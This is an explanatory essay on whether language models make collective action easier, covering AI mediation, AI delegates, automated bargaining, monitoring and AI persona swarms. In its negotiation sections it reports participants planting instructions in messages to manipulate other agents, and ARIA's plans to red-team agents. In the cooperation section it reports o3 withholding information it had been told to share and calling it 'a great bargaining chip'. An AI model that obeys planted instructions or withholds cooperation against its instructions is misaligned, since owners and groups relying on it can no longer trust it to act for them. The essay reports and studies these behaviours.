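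In the experiments, participants ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to draft revised statements, which the participants ranked before choosing between the original winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question. Most of the benefit came from the simulated election. A fairly small, dated model trained on participants' earlier rankings predicted people's preferences better than a large general-purpose model that hadn't been trained for the task.

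*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people, who preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but Tessler's team found no such effect when people only shared their opinions with one another. The system at first weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size, but gave minorities extra weight after taking in participants' criticisms. It wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

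But the groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that human mediators are competitive at that size, so the experiments tested the system where people need it least. The 5,734 participants were split across many small discussions and never had to agree as one group. The experiments therefore show better agreement only in small groups and only on statements, and endorsing a statement is a much smaller commitment than joining a rent strike.

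The volume of text is less and less of an obstacle to using the same method with a thousand people, since the amount that leading models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Tessler and colleagues worry more that a statement designed to please a thousand people would be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in ten clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. The residents could inspect all 111 statements and see how each combined statement was built from those below it.

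Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it could fail in a fairly simple way. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents are worried about losing a bus stop, and they are spread evenly among the tables. About half the tables would have one such person, and a fair summary of what ten people have in common could easily leave out a point that only one of them made. If every summary left it out, the worry would be lost before the second round, even though 50 people share it. The extra weight that the Habermas Machine gives to minorities might prevent this, or the organisers could seat people with similar concerns together. Either way, the organisers would be choosing which minorities' concerns stay in the summaries.

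Getting people to take part is another obstacle, and better summaries don't remove it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants talked through their own views with an AI system before joining a live three-person discussion of a policy, such as police use of facial recognition. Others reflected without AI or watched an irrelevant video. The system told participants who asked for facts to look them up themselves, so the experiment tested the effect of reflection rather than of information from the AI. The organisers recruited 1,465 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, but lost about a fifth of them while assembling groups of three, leaving 1,173 in groups where everyone finished. Because the experiment used only three-person groups, it can't show whether larger ones could reach agreement.

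### Sending a delegate to the discussion

Even with a perfect mediator, people have to read, write and come back when the discussion moves on. A delegate, an AI agent that searches, negotiates or decides on someone's behalf, could take part while that person did something else. If it represented them well, their free time would no longer limit how many discussions they joined.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public website. Each user's agent interviews her and keeps written notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. In each discussion it joins, it writes an opinion for her, sometimes proposes a group statement, and ranks the available statements. A voting rule picks the winner, which can change whenever someone joins or edits an opinion. Users never have to be online at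 the same time, which avoids the scheduling problem that caused the three-person experiment to lose some of its recruits.

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. That is about 15 each, far more than most people would write on public questions by hand. But the opinions were suspiciously similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745 on a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes didn't produce more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on other software were just as similar.

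The comparison is imperfect because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview may already hold more unusual views. Still, if agents fill the gaps in their notes with whatever their language model would have written anyway, a discussion among 100 delegates may contain far fewer than 100 people's opinions, and the site would report broad agreement that the users had never reached.

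Users could have corrected their agents, but of the 91 whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own software, only eight revised any. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the opinions, but it seems at least as likely that they had delegated to save time and so didn't check them.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the opinions into a group statement, using two language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best fitted the agents' views, but these averaged only 2.2 and 1.5 from the two judges on a five-point scale of how easily someone could act on them. Asking a single model to "be specific" raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. According to Low and colleagues, agents didn't recognise the more specific statements as their own, but the judges disagreed sharply about this. In the comparisons that counted, one judge preferred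 the specific statement to a plain summary 26% of the time and the other 87%. With only ten discussions and no human judges, we can't tell how steep the trade-off between specificity and agreement is, but some trade-off is plausible. Tenants who all accept "we want safe homes" may not all accept "we will withhold rent from 1 March", which is the kind of statement they would need to agree on to organise a strike.

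Habermolt shows that AI delegates let people take part in more discussions than they otherwise would. This makes participation easier, but it isn't evidence that delegates raise the limit on what people can do together. The discussions averaged only about 17 opinions each, and no group had to carry out what its delegates agreed to.

### Bargaining over terms

People who agree on an aim may still disagree about who pays, who goes first and what they would accept in return. A form can collect an offer from each side, and an auction site can compare bids, but both need someone to decide beforehand what the parties are bargaining about. With a language model, the parties can add issues during the negotiation. Suppose a landlord and her tenants are arguing about next year's rent, where every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. If the tenants badly want the heating fixed before winter,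 and the landlord's repair crew has little to do in autumn, an early repair in return for slightly higher rent could leave both sides better off. Using a language model to ask each side what else matters to them might uncover that deal.

Shahidi and colleagues add that delegates don't get tired or bored. Economists who model bargaining usually assume that people want to finish, because haggling takes up time they could spend on something else. A delegate uses only computing power, so it could start negotiating for a summer rental 18 months ahead, with many landlords at once. Even if it bargains less well than its owner would, a delegate that does a passable job for a few cents may let her take part in deals she would otherwise have ignored.

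The most ambitious version of this idea is in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a personal essay by Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The essay assumes AGI-level agents rather than today's models. It starts from Coase's point that neighbours and polluters could settle many disputes privately if bargaining were cheap. Krier imagines giving everyone an agent that knows their preferences in detail. If your child has asthma, your agent asks a high price for letting diesel lorries onto your street, and a delivery company's agent decides whether to pay it or take another route. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and set a joint price. Krier thinks that work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies.

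This is a direct claim that the limit on what people can do together will rise, since 10,000 residents today can rarely negotiate as one. But Krier recognises that fast communication alone wouldn't make this possible. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any of them can hold out for an absurd price. Krier's remedy is a "bargaining club", in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept and the software makes the developer one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for every homeowner. Krier argues that homeowners do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating can prevent the deal and won't increase their own payment.

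That argument fails for the homeowner with the highest minimum price. Suppose the lowest prices ten homeowners would accept are $5,000, $6,000 and so on up to $14,000. If all of them must agree and everyone gets the same price, that price has to be at least $14,000, for a total of $140,000. The homeowner with the $14,000 minimum gains nothing from that deal, because it pays her only the least she would take. If she claims her minimum is $20,000, the total becomes $200,000. A developer who can afford that will pay it, and she gets an extra $6,000. If the developer can't afford it and walks away, the other nine homeowners lose the deal but she loses nothing, so she has good reason to exaggerate.

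Krier also proposes that people who repeatedly name very high prices pay a fee based on the price they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive. A well-chosen fee might work, but people who really do value their homes that highly would also have to pay it, and the software can't easily tell them apart from those who are bluffing. Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation proposes that delegates tell a neutral AI mediator what their owners want and let it look for a deal, but acknowledges that theorems in economics rule out a mediator that always finds the good deals and never gives anyone a reason to mislead it.

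Krier concedes that bargaining can't settle who holds a right to begin with. In Coase's account, who holds it first changes only who pays, but Krier points out that wealth affects what people can offer or refuse. A poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money now. Krier would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and keep courts to enforce the contracts.

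One reader of the essay objected that some of the effort of making a deal is useful because it shows that a person is serious. When AI makes tailored job applications trivial to send, employers can no longer learn much from them. A coalition of 10,000 residents could have the same problem. If a factory owner knows that the residents joined without doing anything, he may doubt that they would turn up to a hearing or pay a lawyer, which would weaken the coalition's threat.

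*The AI Layoff Trap* examines the idea of giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her. In its model, firms that automate reduce their workers' spending, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. An agent could win the worker severance pay, which would reduce automation somewhat. But it couldn't bargain over the harm to rival firms, because the owners who bear that harm aren't part of the negotiation.

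An agreement among the firms would address the right problem, but nearly all of them would have to join. In the model, a coalition of M out of N firms still automates more than would be best for the firms as a whole, by an amount proportional to 1 − M/N. With 100 firms, this excess is proportional to 0.99 for a firm acting alone and 0.50 for a coalition of 50. If half the industry organised, it would therefore remove only about half of its own members' excess, while the other firms carried on as before. Easier bargaining would help such a coalition form, but its members would still be tempted to defect.

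### Experiments with negotiating agents

Experiments in which language models negotiate for people give more evidence about two-sided deals than about large coalitions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations. Agents with a warm style generally did better, and dominant ones were particularly good at claiming a larger share. Some participants found tactics that have no human equivalent, such as planting instructions in a message to manipulate the other side's model. The competition shows that people can delegate bargaining on a very large scale, but each negotiation had only two sides, and getting 100,000 people to agree to a single deal is a much harder problem.

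Delegates also make mistakes that their owners might not notice. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 bargained with each other under different amounts of information. One exchange included a false claim about costs. When bargaining over a single good, Sonnet sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal, even though it had information on its own costs or on how much the good was worth to it. In one case a safeguard blocked such a trade, and both agents got nothing. A person who delegates one purchase might catch an error like this, but an association that relied on 5,000 delegates would have to expect some of its members to be bound to terms they would never have accepted.

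Contracts might help delegates do more than exchange promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a set of bargaining tasks that test whether self-interested agents cooperate when they can write their own contracts. It addresses the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that agents could make detailed, individual agreements cheap. Such a benchmark can show whether agents find terms that benefit everyone involved. To show that agents raise the limit on what people can do together, an experiment would also have to add parties until groups without the technology failed, and check whether the people behind the agents went along with the result.

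Negotiations among many agents could bring problems that don't arise between two. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, considers creators whose agents license their work to AI companies. If a dozen agents ask for the same work at once, the creator's agent may read this as high demand and raise its price, and all twelve may then leave. Rigid rules can also prevent a deal that both sides want. An agent that offers a discount only after three refusals will never agree with one that walks away after two. A person would probably notice and make an exception, and an agent could too if its instructions left room for judgement. But the more room they leave, the harder it is for the agent's owner to know what she has agreed to.

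## The costs of coordination that remain or grow

Some obstacles to collective action remain even after a language model has helped people reach an agreement. Suppose a thousand households with the same landlord have used one to find one another, settle their differences and agree to withhold their rent from 1 March. Some will pay anyway, out of fear or because they always meant to. If the landlord announces that half of them have paid, the organisers will need to find out whether that's true. If he says he has mended the roof, somebody will have to climb up and look. Families who receive eviction notices will want a person beside them in court. And however well the organisers word their demands, a rent freeze that starts in June won't benefit a tenant who is moving out in May.

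Easier agreement is therefore not enough for Premise 2 to hold. Language models must also reduce the costs that come after agreement, or those costs must not be what stops the group.

Keeping an agreement gets harder as a group grows, even if nearly everyone is reliable. If each member independently keeps her promise 99% of the time, everyone will keep it about 90% of the time in a group of ten, 37% in a group of 100, and less than 1% in a group of 500. If a plan needs everybody, a tool that recruits more members makes the plan more likely to fail. A strike that can survive losing one household in ten is much safer, since a group of 500 members this reliable would almost never lose that many. But real tenants don't decide independently. When a few neighbours give in, others notice, and Granovetter's thresholds then apply to leaving the strike, with each tenant giving in once enough others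 have.

### Monitoring, arbitration and confidential checks

Krier hopes that AGI-level agents will remove the cost of enforcing agreements as well as the cost of making them. *Scaling Trust* (2026), from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, sets out in more detail what that would take. It is the founding document in which Obadia claims that AI is collapsing transaction costs, but much of it lists things that nobody can yet do well. Agents would have to know what their owners want and be capable enough for the job, and ARIA leaves these problems mainly to industry. Agents would also have to deal safely with other agents that have competing aims, hold private information and may be hostile, which is the problem ARIA's programme addresses.

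Language models could probably help soonest with monitoring. A model could read thousands of online quotes and invoices and flag any plumber who charges less than the agreed price, or read tenants' payment records and flag anyone who paid during a rent strike. The model would have to be very accurate. Suppose 100 of 5,000 members are cheating, and the model catches 95% of cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of honest members. It would accuse 95 cheats and 245 honest people. To keep wrongful accusations below a tenth of the total, it could flag only about one honest member in 500. A person could check each accusation before anyone acted on it, but that would take up time the organisers hoped to save.

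Some members would agree to a check only if it were confidential. A tenant may be willing to prove that she has withheld her rent without wanting her neighbours to see her bank statement. ARIA hopes to use two technologies for this. Programmable cryptography lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted, or prove that it carried out a calculation correctly. ARIA says it isn't yet practical for many applications. Secure hardware, which runs a program in a protected part of a chip, is practical today but gives weaker guarantees, so ARIA suggests using it where less is at stake. A model running on such a chip could read the tenant's statement, report only whether she had paid, then erase what it had read. ARIA calls provable erasure of this kind "verifiable forgetting".

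None of this would show that the bank statement was genuine, because cryptography can prove what a program did with a document but not that the document was true. The problem is worse for physical facts, such as whether the roof still leaks. ARIA wants to fund a new research field on how an agent could tell that a sensor reading is authentic or that a factory made something as claimed, and it says parts of that field barely exist.

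ARIA also expects agents to make promises that people can't. An agent could let others inspect its code, or provably give up some of its own options. This would help when the agent controls everything the promise depends on, as with a digital payment. But if an agent binds itself not to pay the rent, the tenant it acts for can still pay by cheque.

Agents that talk to strangers are also exposed to planted instructions like those in the negotiation competition. ARIA plans an open competition, the Arena, that will score agents both on finishing their tasks and on obeying their owners' security rules, while rival teams try to make them break those rules. ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Trust*, describes a physical space where agents will run small businesses, and puts the programme's backing at nearly £50m. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one of the programme's early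 projects, which studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules for dealing with one another. This is serious work on enforcement, but most of it is still planned.

Disputes will arise even if monitoring works. A language model could read both sides' documents and propose a ruling within minutes, which would be useful when the sum in dispute is smaller than a lawyer's fee, but the ruling would settle the dispute only if the loser complied. The American Arbitration Association's *identity trust and the legal foundations of agentic commerce* criticises the industry for concentrating on letting agents pay. Agents also need ways to establish who they are, record what they agreed and resolve disputes when a payment or service goes wrong. For a model's ruling to have legal force, the parties would probably have to agree in advance to be bound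 by it. The law would also have to recognise an agent's power to make that agreement for its owner, and a court would have to be willing to enforce the ruling.

Courts won't enforce an agreement to fix prices, so plumbers who want to fix prices have to police each other. ARIA wants AI agents to be able to make and enforce contracts without intermediaries. That would help the plumbers more than groups with lawful agreements, which can already go to court. ARIA acknowledges the risk that agents or malicious people who have learned cryptography could "collude and cartelise against humans".

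### How review became the bottleneck in software

Software companies provide the best measurements so far of what happens when AI greatly reduces the effort needed for one stage of joint work. Programmers who share a codebase submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before the change becomes part of the product. AI can now write most of the changes, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept them.

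*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2. AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

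The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

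People still did more reviewing in total. If we combine these shares with the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that got a human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no human looked at rose about ninefold. The company kept up mainly by deciding that people didn't need to read every pull request.

That may have been a reasonable decision. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They point out that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company had unusually good conditions, including unlimited AI budgets, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry.

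AI doesn't obviously help developers keep up with the code waiting for review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Many said it freed them to think about design rather than small errors, and 71% said their reviewing had shifted that way. But more agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss a design with them less before writing the code. When trying something out takes little effort, people skip the conversation and leave the reviewer to find the disagreement. These are self-reports, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

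The pattern also appears outside companies with productivity targets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines also fell for all pull requests, including those with no detectable AI involvement, possibly because reviewers had too much to read.

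*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to track the effects of AI tools beyond coding, through to software releases and usage. Three successive generations of tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

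Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula shows what such a low number implies. Let A be the work that AI speeds up, H the work that still needs people, and Y the output:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are invented. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, raises Y only to 1.24, and even an infinite A would raise it only to 1.26. Beyond that 180% increase, faster AI adds very little unless people do more of their part or AI takes some of it over. This limit is much lower than the fivefold growth in the earlier model of group size, partly because this formula holds human effort fixed.

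Checking is harder for a tenants' association than for a software team. Programmers are paid to review code, their managers can order them to do it, and a computer can run automatic tests. No such test can show whether a neighbour has secretly paid her rent. Colleagues also aren't usually trying to cheat each other, so a company can skip some checks at modest risk, whereas members of a price-fixing ring would soon offer discounts if the ring stopped checking.

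In another respect the tenants have it easier, because a rent strike has far fewer interlocking parts than a large program and one careless member won't break it. The software studies also didn't test whether more people could work together or complete a more complex product than before. Three times as many pull requests could just mean many more small improvements. The studies do support the idea that making one stage easier turns the next stage, here human attention, into the bottleneck, but they don't show how much the limit on joint action rose. It may not have risen at all for tenants who could already agree but were afraid to strike.

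### How cheap text can lower the ceiling

Language models could also reduce what a group can do. Groups rely on messages to judge how many real supporters they have. Writing a letter of support used to take a stranger an evening, so a hundred different letters were decent evidence of many supporters. A model can now write a hundred in different voices for very little money, but a person still has to check them. The same imbalance between writing and checking can overload public offices.

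The campaign described earlier would save each of 5,000 tenants $600 a year. If software cut its cost from $60,000 to $500, one annoyed tenant could profitably run it alone. If the organisers also had to confirm that each supporter exists and really rents from the landlord, at $5 a person, that would add $25,000. At least 43 tenants would then have to split the cost for each to come out ahead, so free-riding would matter again. The organisers could instead check a random 100 supporters for $500 to estimate the share of fakes to within about ten percentage points. But the total cost would then be $1,000, more than any one tenant stands to gain, and the organisers still wouldn't know which of the unchecked supporters are fake.

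*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), later published in *Science*, describes a more organised form of fakery, in which a network, or "swarm", of AI-run personas pursues a common goal while seeming to be unconnected people. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to spot because they mostly repeated the same message. A swarm could adapt to each audience and create a "synthetic consensus", an impression that people on different sides of a dispute already agree. It could also keep groups apart, making real agreement between them harder, or send a journalist or dissident large amounts of abuse that looked spontaneous. Some operators might welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation would make people doubt genuine support as well.

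This argument is mainly about what swarms could do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, treats fully developed swarms as a plausible near-future threat. It predicts an earlier stage in which AI supplies the volume while people supply local knowledge, credibility and strategy.

Doubt can stop a group even if nobody has faked anything. Suppose a tenant will join a strike only if at least 300 other households do, and the organisers' website shows 400 pledges. She joins if she believes them, but if she suspects that three in ten are fake, she counts on only 280 and stays at home. If other tenants reason the same way, a strike that 400 households honestly promised to join may attract only a few dozen. The landlord could cause this just by spreading a rumour about fake pledges.

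The failure could then make the next attempt harder. Tenants who saw 400 pledges and a few dozen strikers have good reason to trust the next website less. Once readers discount everyone's numbers, organisers have less to gain from publishing true ones and less to lose from inflating them. As more organisers inflate their numbers, checking takes more work and trust falls further. If this continued, people might stop acting on any message from a stranger, which would end much of the collective action that depends on strangers.

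It may not go that far, for several reasons. Fake supporters can set off real action, since someone who will join once two others have may join after seeing two people who don't exist. Groups can also ask members to vouch for one another or to meet once in person. A union branch or a congregation whose members already know each other would lose little. The damage would fall mostly on strangers with a common aim, who are also the people language models were supposed to help find one another. Doubts about who is real would hold back some harmful groups too. A plumber invited into a price-fixing ring by a friendly stranger would have to wonder whether she was talking to a competitor, a machine or an investigator. No study here measures how much collective action people have given up because of such doubts, so the argument remains plausible but untested.

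### What delegates do when they have to cooperate

AI delegates could in principle take over some of the work of keeping agreements, if they reliably did their part. Two relevant sets of experiments put AI agents together with other AI agents or with simple scripts. Neither tested human groups, so they can't show whether people who used such agents would achieve more.

Yadav and colleagues first tested a case without conflicting interests. Ten copies of the same model played for 20 rounds. Each started with its own pieces of information and earned money by completing tasks that needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had each piece. Sharing was free, senders kept their copies, and the researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted promptly completed about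 204 tasks.

To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software made all the requests, and the agents had to decide whether to answer. In another, the software answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit their tasks. The models failed in different ways, as the figures for four of the eight show. Each figure is a percentage of the simple program's score.

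| Model | Full game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the work, since it scored 95% when the software answered for it. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it was withholding information, and its private notes support this. About 39% of them contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody in the game had anything to bargain for. But o3-mini, which had answered nearly 95% of requests in the full game, did much worse when the software made requests than when its own copies did. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, so the low scores in that column may not all reflect unwillingness.

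Small changes helped considerably. Giving agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the simple program's. Telling GPT-5-mini the best procedure doubled its output. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have overtaken them, so the scores are a poor guide to today's delegates. The results still show that a delegate can fail to help even when it understands the task and has nothing to lose by helping.

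Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested newer models on a problem where interests do conflict. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose all their savings with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p), which is also 20 when p is 50%. The group therefore does best to reach the target exactly when the risk is above 50%, and to contribute nothing when it is below. At any risk, each player would rather the others contributed.

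People respond to the risk in this game. In the original experiment with human players, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed close to an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. Several models could identify which choice paid better at a given risk but contributed the same amount anyway.

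At high risk, a delegate that always pays its share can solve free-riding. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game. Replacing one of them with Qwen3-235B, which often paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, cut the success rate to 11 games in 30. One missing payment of 2 units leaves the pool at 118, just short of the target, which puts everyone's savings at risk. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 survived the same defector because they contributed more than they needed to. But Grok contributed so much that its players could expect to keep only about 5 units each, against an average of 25.5 under the best play.

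Owners can also change what their delegates do. When the prompt said that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku's contributions at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. At 90% risk, Haiku still contributed about 20, but Qwen's contributions fell to about 10. Huynh and colleagues then simulated what would happen if players copied whichever model earned more. In a population of only six, the lowest contributor tended to spread, because the player who contributes least in a group keeps the most. At 90% risk, such groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a larger, mixed population, Gemini's strategy of contributing exactly an equal share spread instead when the risk was moderate or high. So it may matter whether people compare a delegate with the others in one small group or with results across many groups.

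These results come from one game, played in English with ten runs of each condition. Huynh and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which human players who delegated to artificial agents reached the target more often. In that game an agent can make its owner's whole contribution, but in a rent strike it can't.

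## Friction as an unplanned safeguard

Premise 3 is that the difficulty of organising is the main obstacle to some harmful joint actions. If harmful plans usually fail for other reasons, language models could make organising much easier without doing much damage. Even if organising were easy, neighbours who want a hostel closed might leave its residents alone because they think harassment is wrong, or because the police would arrest them.

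Friction is any expense, delay or difficulty that holds back an action without forbidding it. A group has a friction-bounded capability if it is free and willing to do something but doesn't, because organising it takes too much time, money or effort. To tell friction apart from law, conscience and fear of punishment, we can ask whether the act would occur if organising took none of these and nothing else changed. The neighbours might well flood the council with objections to the hostel's planning application, but they still wouldn't harass anyone. The tenants from earlier might send their landlord a joint letter about repairs, but many would still be too afraid of eviction to join a rent strike.

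The test can also show how much depends on friction. Suppose a city fines 1,000 drivers £70 each, halves the fine for anyone who pays within two weeks, and receives 50 appeals. Of the 950 who pay, 300 think they deserved the fine, 250 don't want to risk losing the discount, and 400 think the fine was wrong but are put off by the paperwork. If the paperwork took no effort, those 400 would appeal too, and the city would receive 450 appeals when it has probably hired staff for 50.

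People often have more than one reason to hold back. A driver who hates paperwork and also feels guilty won't appeal just because the paperwork disappears. Premise 3 therefore holds only if removing friction is enough to change what people do. It may not be enough for the plumbers, since price-fixing is illegal and members of a ring are tempted to cheat. People are also poor judges of what they would do if it took no effort. Better evidence comes from activities that technology has already made much easier.

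### Protections that nobody wrote down

Lawmakers have little reason to forbid what is too difficult or expensive for almost anyone to do. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) argues that people therefore rely on many protections that are not written into law. Laws, prices, social norms and physical obstacles all regulate behaviour by making some actions harder or less attractive. Some obstacles are deliberate, such as a fence. Others are side effects of the technology available at the time, and Surden calls these "latent structural constraints".

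Court files are one of his examples. Many are public, and some contain social security numbers and financial details. When the files were on paper, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large folders and read through thousands of pages, which protected most people well enough. That protection disappeared when courts put searchable records online. The effect on the people named in the files was much like repealing a privacy law, though no legislature had voted to do so.

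Surden thinks lawmakers overlook such protections because they seldom ask what prevents an unwanted act as long as something does. The absence of a law therefore doesn't show that anyone decided to allow the act. He borrows from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined one person's right by other people's duty to refrain from something. If an act is so difficult or expensive that others reliably refrain from it, the person this protects has something close to a right. Surden wants policymakers to consider openly whether the law should preserve that protection, but he doesn't claim that it always should.

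A high cost can protect people better than a law does, as long as the cost stays high. Drivers can break a speed limit and risk the penalty, but they can't go faster than their car can. However, the protection can disappear abruptly. Suppose many snoops would each pay up to $20 to see a stranger's file. None of them will look if the cost of finding it falls from $200 to $25, but they all will if it then falls to $15.

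Surden points to the same pattern in copyright. Copying a book used to take expensive equipment, and lawmakers could rely on that when they wrote the rules. Photocopiers, personal computers and the internet removed the obstacle, and publishers tried to make copying difficult again with software locks.

His examples mostly concern one party prying into another's affairs, but the reasoning extends to groups. A rule that lets any resident object to a planning application may work only because few residents bother. But groups face several obstacles at once, so removing one may not be enough to let them act. When AI made writing code easier, for example, reviewing it became the bottleneck. We should therefore expect fewer sudden changes in what groups do than in what a single prying party does.

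### The cost of following a suspect

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a surveillance case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito joked that the eighteenth-century equivalent would have required a very tiny constable to hide in a coach for weeks. He wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

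Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a car unnoticed takes about five cars, each with one agent and $5 an hour in running costs, for a total of $275 an hour. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, which costs $200 in wages, plus a monthly fee of about $40.

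| Method | Total for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $30 | $0.04 |

The money that once paid for following one suspect for four weeks would now pay for following 770 with GPS, because agents no longer have to follow them in person. The beeper, an older radio transmitter, saved much less because two agents still had to drive behind the suspect day and night.

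Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for courts: a new technique that makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and should be subject to constitutional limits. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, though it fits the Court's decisions, which allowed beepers on public roads in the 1980s but not the tracker in *Jones*. However, the majority in *Jones* relied on the device being physically attached to the car. The argument about cost appears in separate opinions, although five of the nine justices supported some version of it.

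These rough estimates leave out the cost of the equipment and of the time someone spends studying the data, and they don't measure how many more people the police followed. Bankston and Soltani cite a survey of more than seventy police agencies in which 83% of respondents used GPS to track suspects, so the police did take up the cheaper method. The estimates support a limited version of Premise 3. The law had allowed police to follow people on public roads, but the expense protected most people from being followed for weeks.

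### Offices that expect few letters

Councils, ombudsmen and courts often have to deal with everyone who writes to them, but they have only enough staff for the usual number. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes the danger of "congested bureaucracy". Writing a comment or an appeal takes effort, which keeps the volume within what officials can read. AI removes much of that effort, but many agencies still have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. Each person then has a reason to submit more to be noticed, and everyone's case moves more slowly.

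The agency may protect itself with complicated forms or a paid fast lane, which are easiest for people with time and money. This can happen even if every submission is honest and polite. Checking each message separately would not reveal a problem, because the damage comes from the total number of messages.

An organised group can cause this kind of overload without AI. After the 2020 US election, coordinated activists sent local election offices large numbers of public records requests. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI could let groups with less time or commitment use the same tactic.

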